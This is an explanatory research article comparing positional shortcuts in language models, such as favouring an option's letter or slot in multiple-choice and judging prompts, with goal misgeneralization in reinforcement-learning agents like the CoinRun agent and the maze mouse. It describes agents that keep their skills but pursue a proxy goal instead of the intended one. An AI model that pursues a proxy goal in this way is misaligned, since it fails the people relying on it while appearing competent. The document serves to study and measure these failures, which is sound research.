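# Positional shortcuts in language models, compared with location goals in reinforcement-learning agents

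## What is a location proxy, and what would its counterpart in text be?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes choose an answer because of its letter or its place in a list, so reordering the options changes their choice. A positional shortcut is a rule that selects an answer by its label or position instead of its content. Agents that learn to play video games can go wrong in a way that looks similar. Researchers train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and an algorithm strengthens the ones that led to reward. If the rewarded object stayed in one place throughout training, the trained agent may keep heading for that place after someone moves the object. The place is then a location proxy. The standard example is a game with a coin in it.

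### The coin at the end of the level

Karl Cobbe and colleagues presented CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. CoinRun is a simple platform game in the style of Sonic. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. Colliding with an obstacle kills the character. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, and the level ends when the character gets the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 time steps. A program can generate many levels, each from a seed number, so an agent cannot get far by memorizing a route.

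The training levels differ in nearly everything except the position of the coin, which is always at the right end. Suppose one agent has learned to fetch the coin and another has learned to go right until the level ends. Both earn the same reward on every training level, so the reward cannot distinguish between them. Such training is confounded, meaning that a surface feature (here the right end of the level) predicts reward as well as the intended feature (the coin) does.

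In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin beside the wall at the right end, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still ran, jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

How often the agents missed the coin is hard to interpret, because a coin in the middle of a level lies more or less on the way, and an agent that ignores it can still bump into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, a paper mainly about their company's own algorithm, trained the ordinary agent for comparison and ran it through 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference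 could easily come from dodging monsters. They also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

A cleaner control is to make the coin invisible. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this when they replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent's average reward hardly changed, so it had been collecting coins only by accident. In the control run by Langosco and colleagues, agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. The two groups used different training algorithms, and the network in the replication had a memory, which may or may not explain the different results.

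Programs often fail in unfamiliar situations because their capabilities break down. In the slides for their talk, Langosco and colleagues give an example in which a change of contrast disrupts the agent's perception of the game. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an objective other than the intended one. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted agents that died or got stuck as capability failures, and agents that reached the end without the coin as cases of goal misgeneralization. The recordings on the page *coinrun videos*, which Shah's team picked at random, make the difference easy to see. The character dodges monsters and obstacles, arrives at the end, and stays there with no reward until time runs out.

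Langosco and colleagues also put the distinction into a formula. Take a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did, and ask how probable it is under two kinds of explanation. The first averages over goals:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

Here $R$ ranges over possible reward functions, $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the prior weight of each one, and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce the behavior $\tau$. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is the same kind of average over "devices", policies that turn observations into moves without optimizing anything. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

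The paper works this out for a small grid world. For a policy that walks to the square where the goal used to be, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under goals and 30 under devices (lower means a better explanation), which strongly favors the goal explanation. For a policy that had memorized one path and moved at random off it, the values were 72 under goals and 69 under devices, which the formula converts to only a 7% chance of being an agent. The paper acknowledges that the sums quickly become intractable for anything large, so in CoinRun itself the judgment is based on counting outcomes and watching the agent play.

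Shah and colleagues' definition is looser and does not depend on reinforcement learning. A model misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it could do the intended task with at most a little tuning, but instead behaves in a way consistent with pursuing a different goal. The model need not contain any representation of a goal. The definition therefore also applies to language models. One of their examples is Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. Its prompt contained ten dialogues about sums with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks for each value before answering. When Gopher was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

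In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents of Langosco and colleagues miss it far less often in the test, and more randomness helped further. Shah and colleagues spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere, including places where it had never met one. The agents could therefore readily learn to fetch a coin, but the original training had not required it.

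### Which proxy, and does the agent register the coin?

Moving the coin shows that the agent does not follow the coin, but not what it follows instead. Every training level ends in a wall, so "go to the wall" fits the training data as well as "go right" does. To distinguish between the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which means that it was going right rather than to the wall.

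Besides the actor, which picks the moves, the CoinRun network has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and in the permeable-wall runs they typically peaked just left of the wall. Across 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. Strictly speaking, then, the actor has a directional proxy and only the critic has a location proxy. This distinction matters more for text than for a platform game, because in text the last option, the option marked D and the option nearest the end are usually the same.

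The agent may register the coin and pass it by, or it may not register the coin at all. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question indirectly. The agent could hand over to an expert policy whenever its own action probabilities showed that it was unsure. It mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the misplaced coin, even though the coin's position was the only thing in the level that had changed.

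Trinh and colleagues then trained a second policy, on the test levels themselves, to decide when to call the expert. When its input was the raw game image, this policy called for help 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. When its input was the agent's internal features, it called 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without. This version had learned to call for help near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That may be a little strong, because the features they describe come from the network's penultimate layer, just before the choice of a move, and information irrelevant to the move could have been lost by then. The coin might still be represented in earlier layers.

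### Cheese near the corner

The other relevant agent, a mouse in a maze, learned a location proxy in the strict sense. Langosco and colleagues trained it with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner and tested it with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse went to the corner. They then trained it with the cheese placed at random within a region in that corner, which they enlarged in steps from size 1 to size 16. The mouse got better at reaching cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

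*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these networks, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork, where one way leads to the cheese and the other to the corner, the mouse took the way to the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it was not simply heading for the corner. Three distances (fork to cheese as the mouse walks, fork to cheese in a straight line, and cheese to corner) predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The team's original post, which has the same title, reports that the mouse got the cheese in 69.1% of mazes with a fork in another sample. The strongest single factor there was how close the cheese was to the corner.

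Alexander Turner, who worked on both the post and the paper, objects on these grounds to the usual account, in which several goals earn full reward in training and the only open question is which of them the agent ends up with. With the cheese somewhere among 25 squares, "go to the corner" does not earn full reward, because a mouse that reached the corner would still have to find the cheese. If reward determined the goal, training should have produced a mouse that reliably seeks cheese, but it produced one that reliably seeks neither cheese nor the corner. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* acknowledges that the odd runs were at first dismissed as exceptions to a mixture of two goals, and that this was later judged to be a mistake.

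The objection is valid but limited. It does not apply to CoinRun or to the original maze with the cheese fixed in the corner, because in both the proxy earned all the available reward. But it does rule out dividing agents into those that follow the object and those that follow the place, since the same network can do either, depending on the distances involved. There is no obvious reason to expect language models to fit these categories any better.

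The maze network also differs internally from the CoinRun agent. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track where the cheese is. They tested this by replacing the activity of those channels with their activity from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was elsewhere, and in 11% when it was in the same spot. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large value was often enough to send the mouse towards a square they chose, though this didn't work for some squares.

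The mouse and the CoinRun agent fail in ways that look alike from the outside. But the mouse's network represents the cheese's location, even though the mouse sometimes goes to the corner instead, while the CoinRun agent's network seems not to represent the coin. This is most likely because the mouse needed to know where the cheese was within the five-by-five region during training, whereas the coin's position gave the CoinRun agent no information beyond what the wall provided.

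### How rare can the exceptions be?

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels was enough to shift the agent from the location proxy towards the coin. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured this threshold in their own mazes, where the favoured corner is the top left. They call a level distinguishing if following the proxy and pursuing the true goal require different behaviour, and write $\alpha$ for the share of such levels in training. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse kept going to the corner until $\alpha$ reached about 10%. In a second maze, the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, and an $\alpha$ of 1% was enough for the mouse to pursue the cheese instead.

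Their explanation scales the reward so that each level is worth between 0 and 1. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training only finds a policy within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one, so if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training can produce the policy that follows the proxy.

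The remedy they study changes what training aims at. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is its shortfall against the best possible policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected reward. An adversary searches for levels with high regret and feeds them to the agent. A mouse that ignores misplaced cheese thus meets more and more misplaced cheese. The authors prove that with a perfect adversary, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective also falls at most $\varepsilon$ short in deployment, however common the distinguishing levels are there.

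Real adversaries are imperfect, but every regret-based method tested still worked in the corner maze at $\alpha$ = 1%, where ordinary training failed. The strongest method, which could calculate the best possible score for each level exactly, worked at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. With no distinguishing levels, an adversary has nothing to amplify unless it can create such levels by editing others.

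### How a language model answers with a letter

A language model has a line of text in place of a map. The model reads the text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. From all the tokens so far the network computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, and this number is the token's logit. A fixed formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

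$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To write, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. The game agents choose their moves in much the same way. The maze network outputs fifteen logits, which give the probabilities of its next move.

A multiple-choice prompt contains a question, some options and a cue for the answer, such as "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? A. Oxygen B. Nitrogen C. Carbon dioxide D. Helium. Answer:". The symbol in front of each option is its option label. The next token should be a letter, and testers commonly identify the model's choice in one of two ways. They can compare the logits of A, B, C and D and take the highest, even if some other token is more probable than all four. They can also let the model write, perhaps with some reasoning first, and look for the letter in its output. The two methods can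 give different answers.

A made-up example shows how a preference for a letter would work. Suppose the logits are 3 for C, 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for D. Counting only these four, the probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and the model correctly answers C. If a preference for the letter A adds 1.5 to its logit, A rises to 3.5 and the model answers A instead. If the content had given C a lead of three points instead of one, the model would still have answered C despite the same bonus. The same preference for a letter can therefore change the answers to hard questions without changing the answers to easy ones.

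A judge is a language model that decides which of two or more responses is better. Its prompt typically contains a request, two responses under headings such as "Response A" and "Response B", and an instruction to name the better one. Each response may be a page long, but the judge still answers with a letter, as in the question about plants.

Position is more complicated in a text than in a maze because it can be counted in several ways. In the example, carbon dioxide has the label C. It also has a slot, its place in the list, which is third counting from the first option and second counting from the last. Its context position is its place in the whole text, which shifts if someone puts a page of instructions before the question. Each of these coordinate systems is a sequence frame, and a preference might attach to any one of them.

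### Moving the coin in a text

The counterpart of moving the coin is the permutation test, which repeats a question with the options in a different order to check whether the model's choice follows the content or the position. Usually the labels A to D stay in place and the contents move between them. Four options allow 24 orders, but four rotations are enough to put every content in every slot once. A model that follows the content will pick the same answer, such as carbon dioxide, wherever it appears, rather than picking C every time. For a model judging two responses, the test only requires swapping them and asking again.

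Armstrong's comparison with the script that only moves right also applies to text. A model that answers A to everything scores 25% on a four-option test if the right answers are spread evenly, and 100% if they are all at A, so the total score alone cannot show how the model chooses its answers. The position gap is more informative. To measure it, the tester puts the right answer in each position in turn and subtracts the lowest accuracy from the highest. The gap is 100 points for the model that always answers A and zero for a model that reads the options and knows the answers.

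The permutation test has the same weakness as the original coin test. When the coin was moved, the wall stayed at the right end, so distinguishing "go right" from "go to the wall" required a permeable wall. Reordering the answer contents likewise leaves A at the top and D at the bottom, so the test can separate the effect of content from that of place, but not the effect of the letter from that of the slot. Separating letter from slot requires further edits, which the last column of the table lists alongside the agent experiments.

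| In CoinRun | In text | What separates it from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Content: what the option says | Move the coin; reorder the contents |
| Right end of the level | Slot: a place in the list, such as the last | Take away the wall and keep the place; keep the order and change the letters |
| Wall | Label: the symbol on the option, such as D | Put a wall somewhere else; print D beside the first option |
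| Direction of travel | Distance from the end of the list or text | Let the level continue past the wall; add a fifth and sixth option |

This comparison still has to be tested. Its last row fits worst, because the agent travels to the right step by step, while a language model has the whole prompt available before it produces the first token of an answer. Training also differs. CoinRun puts the coin at the right end of every training level by design, and the exact counterpart would be a language model trained on questions whose right answer is always option A. Nobody designs ordinary training that way. If an ordinary model favours A, it may have picked up a proxy from an accidental imbalance in its training. It may also have a weak default that affects its answer only when the content doesn't settle it, like the bonus of 1.5 in the example, or it may have failed to process the options at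 all.

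## How strongly do current models favour a letter or a slot in multiple-choice questions?

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) found that language models' scores on the same questions changed when the options were reordered. Many later studies used English questions and models of the LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 generation, so their results are weak evidence about the models people use now.

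### The right answer in each position

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran the test on eight newer models. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and DeepSeek-V4 has nearly a thousand times as many. They used MMLU, a standard benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, and asked each question four times, placing the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the results do not distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for its slot.

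For each model, Li and colleagues computed the position gap $\Delta$, the highest of the four accuracies minus the lowest, under four kinds of prompt. Two ask for the letter immediately, one with no examples and one after five worked examples. The other two, also with and without examples, use chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The version without examples prompts this reasoning by adding "Let's think step by step". The table gives the gaps in percentage points for the English questions, with every model in non-thinking mode.

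| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

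The gap is the difference between the best and worst of four scores, so it is above zero even for a model with no preference. At an accuracy of around 80%, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.7 points on this many questions if the four runs were independent. The runs share their questions, so the real figure is probably lower. Nearly all the gaps in the table are therefore too large to be noise, though a gap of 1.0 is close to what an unbiased model would show.

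Li and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that scale greatly reduces the bias. Qwen3-1.7B is clearly the most biased, but among the other models, size hardly predicts the gap in direct answers. Qwen3-235B has a gap of 12.1 points, nearly twice that of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has a gap of 8.1 points, compared with 1.6 for the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. Gaps of 8 to 12 points in models this large matter to anyone who compares models by a few points on a benchmark.

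Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points of accuracy when the right answer moved from A to B, so it got at most 43.1% right with the answer at B. Without the worked examples in the prompt, it lost only 15.3 points. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2 also became more biased with the examples, while the other five models became less biased, some only slightly. Li and colleagues took the examples from an existing collection and suggest that the right letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed. If so, the prompt contains a small version of confounded training, a handful of cases in which the letter helps to predict the answer. Rerunning the test with the right letters balanced across the examples would show whether this caused the extra bias.

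Chain of thought shrank the gap in most cases. Without examples, the gap fell in six of the eight models, stayed at 3.6 points in GPT-5.2 and rose slightly in DeepSeek-V3.2. With examples, it fell in seven, often to between 1 and 2 points. The exception was GPT-5.2, whose gap reached 8.1 points, its largest in English. Li and colleagues describe the bias under this prompt as consistently low and don't discuss the exception.

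They also tested Spanish, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese versions of 1,425 questions, again with "Let's think step by step". Chance alone could produce gaps of about 2 points in this smaller sample, but many were far larger. Averaged over the four languages, the gap was 2.6 points for DeepSeek-V4, 9.2 for GPT-5.2 and 16.1 for Qwen3-30B, compared with 3.4 for Qwen3-30B in English. GPT-5.2 reached 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 in Arabic but only 2.6 in Chinese. Right-to-left script can't fully explain the Arabic result, because Qwen3-235B had a gap of only 1.3 in Arabic. So chain of thought made the gaps fairly small in English, but often failed to do so in other languages.

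The models Li and colleagues tested generally did best when the right answer came first. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) swapped the right answer into each position in questions from Chilean teacher examinations and asked for only the letter. Some models did worse when the right answer was at D, so a general rule that models favour A is too simple.

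Lelièvre and colleagues also found that the average score over the four positions was almost the same as the score on an ordinary run, in which the right answers were spread about evenly over the letters. A preference for one letter raises a model's score on some questions and lowers it on others, so a balanced test can give a fair overall score even when the model's individual answers depend on the order of the options.

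### How high accuracy hides a preference

Position can affect an answer only if the content leaves it some room. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and always gets those right. On the rest it picks its favourite position with probability $q$ and divides its other guesses equally among the remaining three. Its accuracy is $k + (1-k)q$ when the right answer is in the favourite position and $k + (1-k)(1-q)/3$ when it is anywhere else, so

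$$\Delta = (1-k)\,\frac{4q-1}{3}$$

A model with a weaker preference for A can have a larger gap in accuracy between questions where A is correct and questions where it isn't, because the gap also depends on how often the model has to guess. On four-option questions, a model that knows 95% of the answers and always guesses A on the rest has a gap of 5 points. The gap is nearly 17 points for a model that knows half the answers and guesses A on only half of the others.

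A model's accuracy also limits its gap, whether or not this simple picture holds. If its average accuracy over the four positions is $a$, the gap cannot exceed $4(1-a)$, which it reaches only when all the errors fall in one position. At 98% accuracy the limit is 8 points. Part of the difference between small and large models in the table may therefore be a difference in knowledge. The same may be true of the other languages, since a model that understands a language less well has to guess on more questions, but one model's jump from 2.6 to 29.5 points looks too abrupt for this to be the only cause.

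To see the preference by itself, a tester can take away the difference in content. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), and to reply with one letter. None of the models reasoned first. In 170 of the prompts, A and B were the same portfolio. The authors scored each of these prompts with the index

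$$\mathcal{R} = 1 - \frac{|P(A)-P(B)|}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one letter gets all the probability.

Nine of the twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, averaged below 0.1, which means they put more than 95% of the probability on one of two identical options. Llama 3.1 8B was the most balanced at 0.836, a split of about 58 to 42. Of the seven models with open weights, all but Gemma 4 leaned towards the first option.

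A preference for the first option is harmless when the two portfolios are identical, as Buchanan and Foster argue, because the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way, but it can also tip a choice between two that are nearly as good as each other. They remark that the instability in the models' preferences appears when the models are nearly indifferent. When one portfolio offered both a higher return and less risk, all twelve models scored perfectly at favouring it, but this score averages out the effect of position. If the content gives one option a lead of $d$ in logits and the first position adds $b$, the gap between first and second is $d+b$ in one order and $-d+b$ in the other. Buchanan and Foster scored the models on half the difference between these gaps, which is $d$. The perfect scores therefore show that the models registered which portfolio was better, but not that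 they would have picked it in both orders.

The preference also depended on the wording in some models. Presenting the same choice as a compact table raised the index for Ministral 3 from 0.088 to 0.725, and a more neutral phrasing lowered Gemma 2's from 0.797 to 0.173. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B stayed near zero under all three wordings. For at least some models, then, the preference for one option is a default that rewording can largely remove or bring out, which is rather different from the behaviour of an agent that runs to the end of every level.

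None of these tests includes a model released since the summer of 2026. Newer models that miss fewer questions would have even less room to show a gap on MMLU, so measuring their preferences would require harder questions or ones with equally good options.

### Does longer reasoning weaken the preference?

Thinking models are trained to write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues call them nearly immune to position bias, based on tests of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with thinking on and off. Thinking made V3.2's accuracy more even across positions. V4's accuracy was already nearly even, and it fell with thinking on, which Li and colleagues attribute to overthinking easy questions. They report a similar improvement for documents in a long text. Two models from one developer are weak evidence for a claim about thinking models in general.

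Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 five-option questions from ten past LSATs, the admission tests for American law schools. Each model answered the questions once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. GPT-5 got 98.8% right in the original order and 98.7% after shuffling, and Claude Opus 4 got 97.9% and 98.0%. Models that get so few questions wrong can show very little preference for a letter or slot.

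The results for the two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, are more informative. DeepSeek trained both to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1 model. The 7B model got 56.7% right in the original order and 57.5% after shuffling, and the 8B model got 63.2% and 63.1%. Shuffling turned 150 of the 7B model's right answers wrong and 158 of its wrong answers right. Ku takes these near-equal numbers as a sign that the answers were varying at random and not following position.

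That inference doesn't quite work, because a model that always answered A would also gain about as many questions as it lost, provided the right answers were evenly spread in both orders. But two other results in the study support Ku's reading. The models chose the five letters about equally often, which rules out a strong overall favourite. And when Ku put each question to the models five times without shuffling, the small ones gave the same answer all five times on only 35% and 45% of the questions, so many of their answers would change whatever the order.

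*More Thinking, More Bias*, by Wang, reports contrary evidence. Wang scores each question by how strongly a model's answers favour particular positions when the options are reordered, then compares this score with the length of the reasoning. Bias increased with reasoning length in 12 of 13 configurations, including ones with small R1-distilled models like those in the LSAT study.

Some of this correlation between reasoning length and bias would appear in any model that guesses, because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more guessing. Wang therefore controls for accuracy and finds that longer reasoning still goes with more bias among questions the model answers equally well. The control helps, but accuracy is only a rough measure of difficulty. A model may get two questions right equally often, yet answer one immediately and go back and forth on the other.

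Wang also intervened on the reasoning by cutting it off partway and having the model continue. The share of continuations that moved to a favoured position rose from 16% to 32% as the cut came later. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but only long reasoning can be cut late, so hard questions will be overrepresented among the late cuts unless the comparison stays within the same questions.

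The findings of Li and Wang are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Li and colleagues compare answers to the same questions with thinking on and off, while Wang compares short and long reasoning with thinking on. Suppose a model follows position on ten questions out of a hundred when it answers directly, but on only three with thinking on, and those three are the ones it reasons about longest. Thinking has then reduced the bias overall, although the bias still rises with the length of the reasoning.

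The extra length may cause some of the bias, or it may only be a symptom. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models form a guess as soon as they see a problem, and reason at excessive length when later reasoning conflicts with that guess. If the guess comes from position, the conflict would produce long reasoning, and the model would sometimes still answer with its guess. That would explain Wang's correlation without length causing the bias, but applying the finding to position is conjecture, since the paper was explaining overthinking.

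*Value Leakage* (2026) shows that such correlations can be misleading. It studies a different bias, the effect of a model's values on its numerical estimates. In most models, longer reasoning went with lower bias, but the paper warns against concluding that the reasoning helped, because the first estimate affected how long the models reasoned. They reasoned longer when that estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavoured.

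Experimenters can avoid this by setting the amount of reasoning themselves. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) did so for a range of cognitive biases, giving models limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens and recording how many they used. None of the seven models became reliably less biased as it reasoned more. This doesn't settle whether more reasoning reduces option-order bias, but it is evidence against assuming that more reasoning removes biases in general.

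Reasoning may also change fewer answers than its length suggests. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupted models at each step of their reasoning and made them answer. In about half of the multiple-choice examples, the answer never changed from the one the model gave without reasoning, so any increase or decrease in positional preference must come from the other half.

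### Difficulty and the missing right answer

Buchanan and Foster also measured position bias with chain of thought in four of their models, all with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Choices between portfolios often have no right answer, since a riskier portfolio with a higher return may suit one investor and not another. With chain of thought, the first option's advantage in logits ($b$ above) rose from 0.172 to 2.628 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.384 to 1.520 in Ministral 3 and from 0.717 to 2.134 in Gemma 2. In an otherwise tied choice, Llama would have a 54% chance of picking the first option without reasoning and a 93% chance with it.

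In Qwen3-8B the bias went from 0.305 to −1.141, which is a larger bias and favours the second option. The change of sign means little, because this model's average bias was already positive or negative depending on which portfolios the sample included.

These results look like the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. Model size can't explain all of the difference, because Qwen3-8B is in both studies. Chain of thought reduced its gap on MMLU from 6.6 to 5.0 points but increased its bias in choices among portfolios. However, the MMLU gap is measured in points and the portfolio bias as an average in logits. Chain of thought may make a model more decisive, putting nearly all the probability on one letter. Each choice that follows position would then add more to the average, even if such choices were no more common.

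The lack of a right answer is a plausible reason for the contrast. Sound reasoning should lead to a question's right answer in either order, but when there isn't one, a model may build a case for whichever option it discusses first. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that changing the position of answers affected reasoning models' judgments much less on factual questions than on matters of human preference. However, the position tests differed somewhat between the two kinds of data, which may account for some of the difference.

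But this cannot explain Wang's result, because controlling for accuracy requires questions with right answers. Difficulty is a better candidate, since MMLU contains many questions that a large model finds easy, and the longest reasoning probably occurs on the hard ones. But difficulty alone is not enough to produce a favourite letter. The small models in the LSAT study got around 40% of the questions wrong and still spread their answers evenly over the letters. They may have favoured different positions on different questions, which could show up in a score for each question but not in a count of letters.

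So the two explanations cover different parts of the disagreement, and none of these studies varied them separately. An experiment to do that would set the thinking limit in advance, as in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, and show each question with its options in every order. It would need easy questions, hard questions and questions with no right answer. If bias on the same questions rose with the limit, the extra reasoning would be causing it.

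## Is the preference for the letter, the slot or the distance from the end?

A model that answers D too often may favour the letter D, the fourth slot, or whichever option comes last. In an ordinary four-option question, D is always both fourth and last, even when the answers are reordered. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes this problem in a system that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to answer questions about research papers. Over 50 multiple-choice questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Chauhan notes that a single ordering cannot show whether the letter or the final position causes the preference.

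Chauhan asked each question twice more, once with the option texts reversed and once with them rotated, and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. The vote can help whichever explanation is right, because the letters stayed in place and a text that moved away from D also moved away from the end. The count of 22 probably overstates the preference. After the vote, the system still chose D 20 times and got only 4 questions wrong, so D must have been the right answer to at least 16 of the 50, somewhat more than an even spread would give.

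### Content plus label plus slot

To separate the possible causes, give each option a score with a part for its content, a part for its label and a part for its slot:

$$z = c + \lambda + \sigma$$

Here $c$ is the content's contribution to the score, $\lambda$ is the preference for the label and $\sigma$ is the preference for the slot. The scores act as logits, so a softmax turns them into probabilities.

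Take a question with four options. The right one has a content score of 1.0 and the others have 0. The labels make no difference, but the first slot carries a bonus of 1.5. If the right answer is in slot one, its score is 2.5 and its probability is

$$\frac{e^{2.5}}{e^{2.5}+3} \approx 0.80$$

If the right answer is in slot three, it keeps its score of 1.0 and a wrong option gets the bonus:

$$\frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0}+e^{1.5}+2} \approx 0.30$$

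The wrong option at the top now has a probability of 0.49, so the model will most often answer A. If the content score were 5.0, the right answer in slot three would have a probability of 0.96. With the same bonus, the difference between the best and the worst slot shrinks from about 50 percentage points to under 4.

Now suppose the 1.5 belongs to the letter A instead of the first slot. As long as A labels the first option, every probability stays the same, because only the sum $\lambda_A + \sigma_1$ affects the score. A split of 1.0 for the letter and 0.5 for the slot would also give the same probabilities.

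The slot term is ambiguous. When every list has four options, the fourth slot is always the last, so a preference for the fourth slot can't be distinguished from a preference for the last one. The table gives the predictions for a model that favours the bottom option.

| Change to a four-option question | If it favours the letter D | If it favours the fourth slot | If it favours the last option |
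|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the contents, keep the letters | Stays at the bottom | Stays at the bottom | Stays at the bottom |
| Swap the letters A and D | Moves to the top | Stays at the bottom | Stays at the bottom |
| Add a fifth option, E | Stays at D | Stays at D | Moves to E |

A complete answer therefore requires changing both the letters and the length of the list, but most of the research has changed only the letters.

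### Removing or shuffling the letters

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models, all now old, from the LLaMA, Vicuna, Falcon and GPT-3.5 families. It measured the recall of each letter, which is how often the model answers correctly when that letter is the right answer. The standard deviation of the recalls shows how uneven they are, and it is near zero for a model with no preference.

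The researchers edited the questions in two ways. The first edit shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Over many questions, each letter appears in every slot, so sorting the results by letter averages out any preference for a slot and leaves any preference for a letter. The second edit removed the letters, so the model had to give the text of its chosen option. The researchers reasoned that any remaining unevenness in the model's choices must come from the slots.

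For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. With about 3,500 questions per letter, chance would produce roughly 0.7, so removing the letters removed nearly all the preference. Zheng and colleagues concluded that these models mainly favour particular letters, and that slots have a smaller and less regular effect.

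The shuffling result is good evidence that the letters affected GPT-3.5's answers, because a pure slot preference would have averaged out. The removal result is weaker evidence, because removing the letters changed the form of the answer as well as the prompt. A model that writes out "carbon dioxide" does not have to turn its choice into a symbol. If a slot preference takes effect only at that step, removing the letters would remove that preference too.

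*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., 2024) compared two ways of reading an answer off the same prompt, with the labels present in both. One takes the most probable symbol, and the other takes the option whose text is most probable, adjusted for length. Using the text generally gave less bias. Answering with a symbol therefore seems to bring out the preference, but the preference could be for either the symbol or its position.

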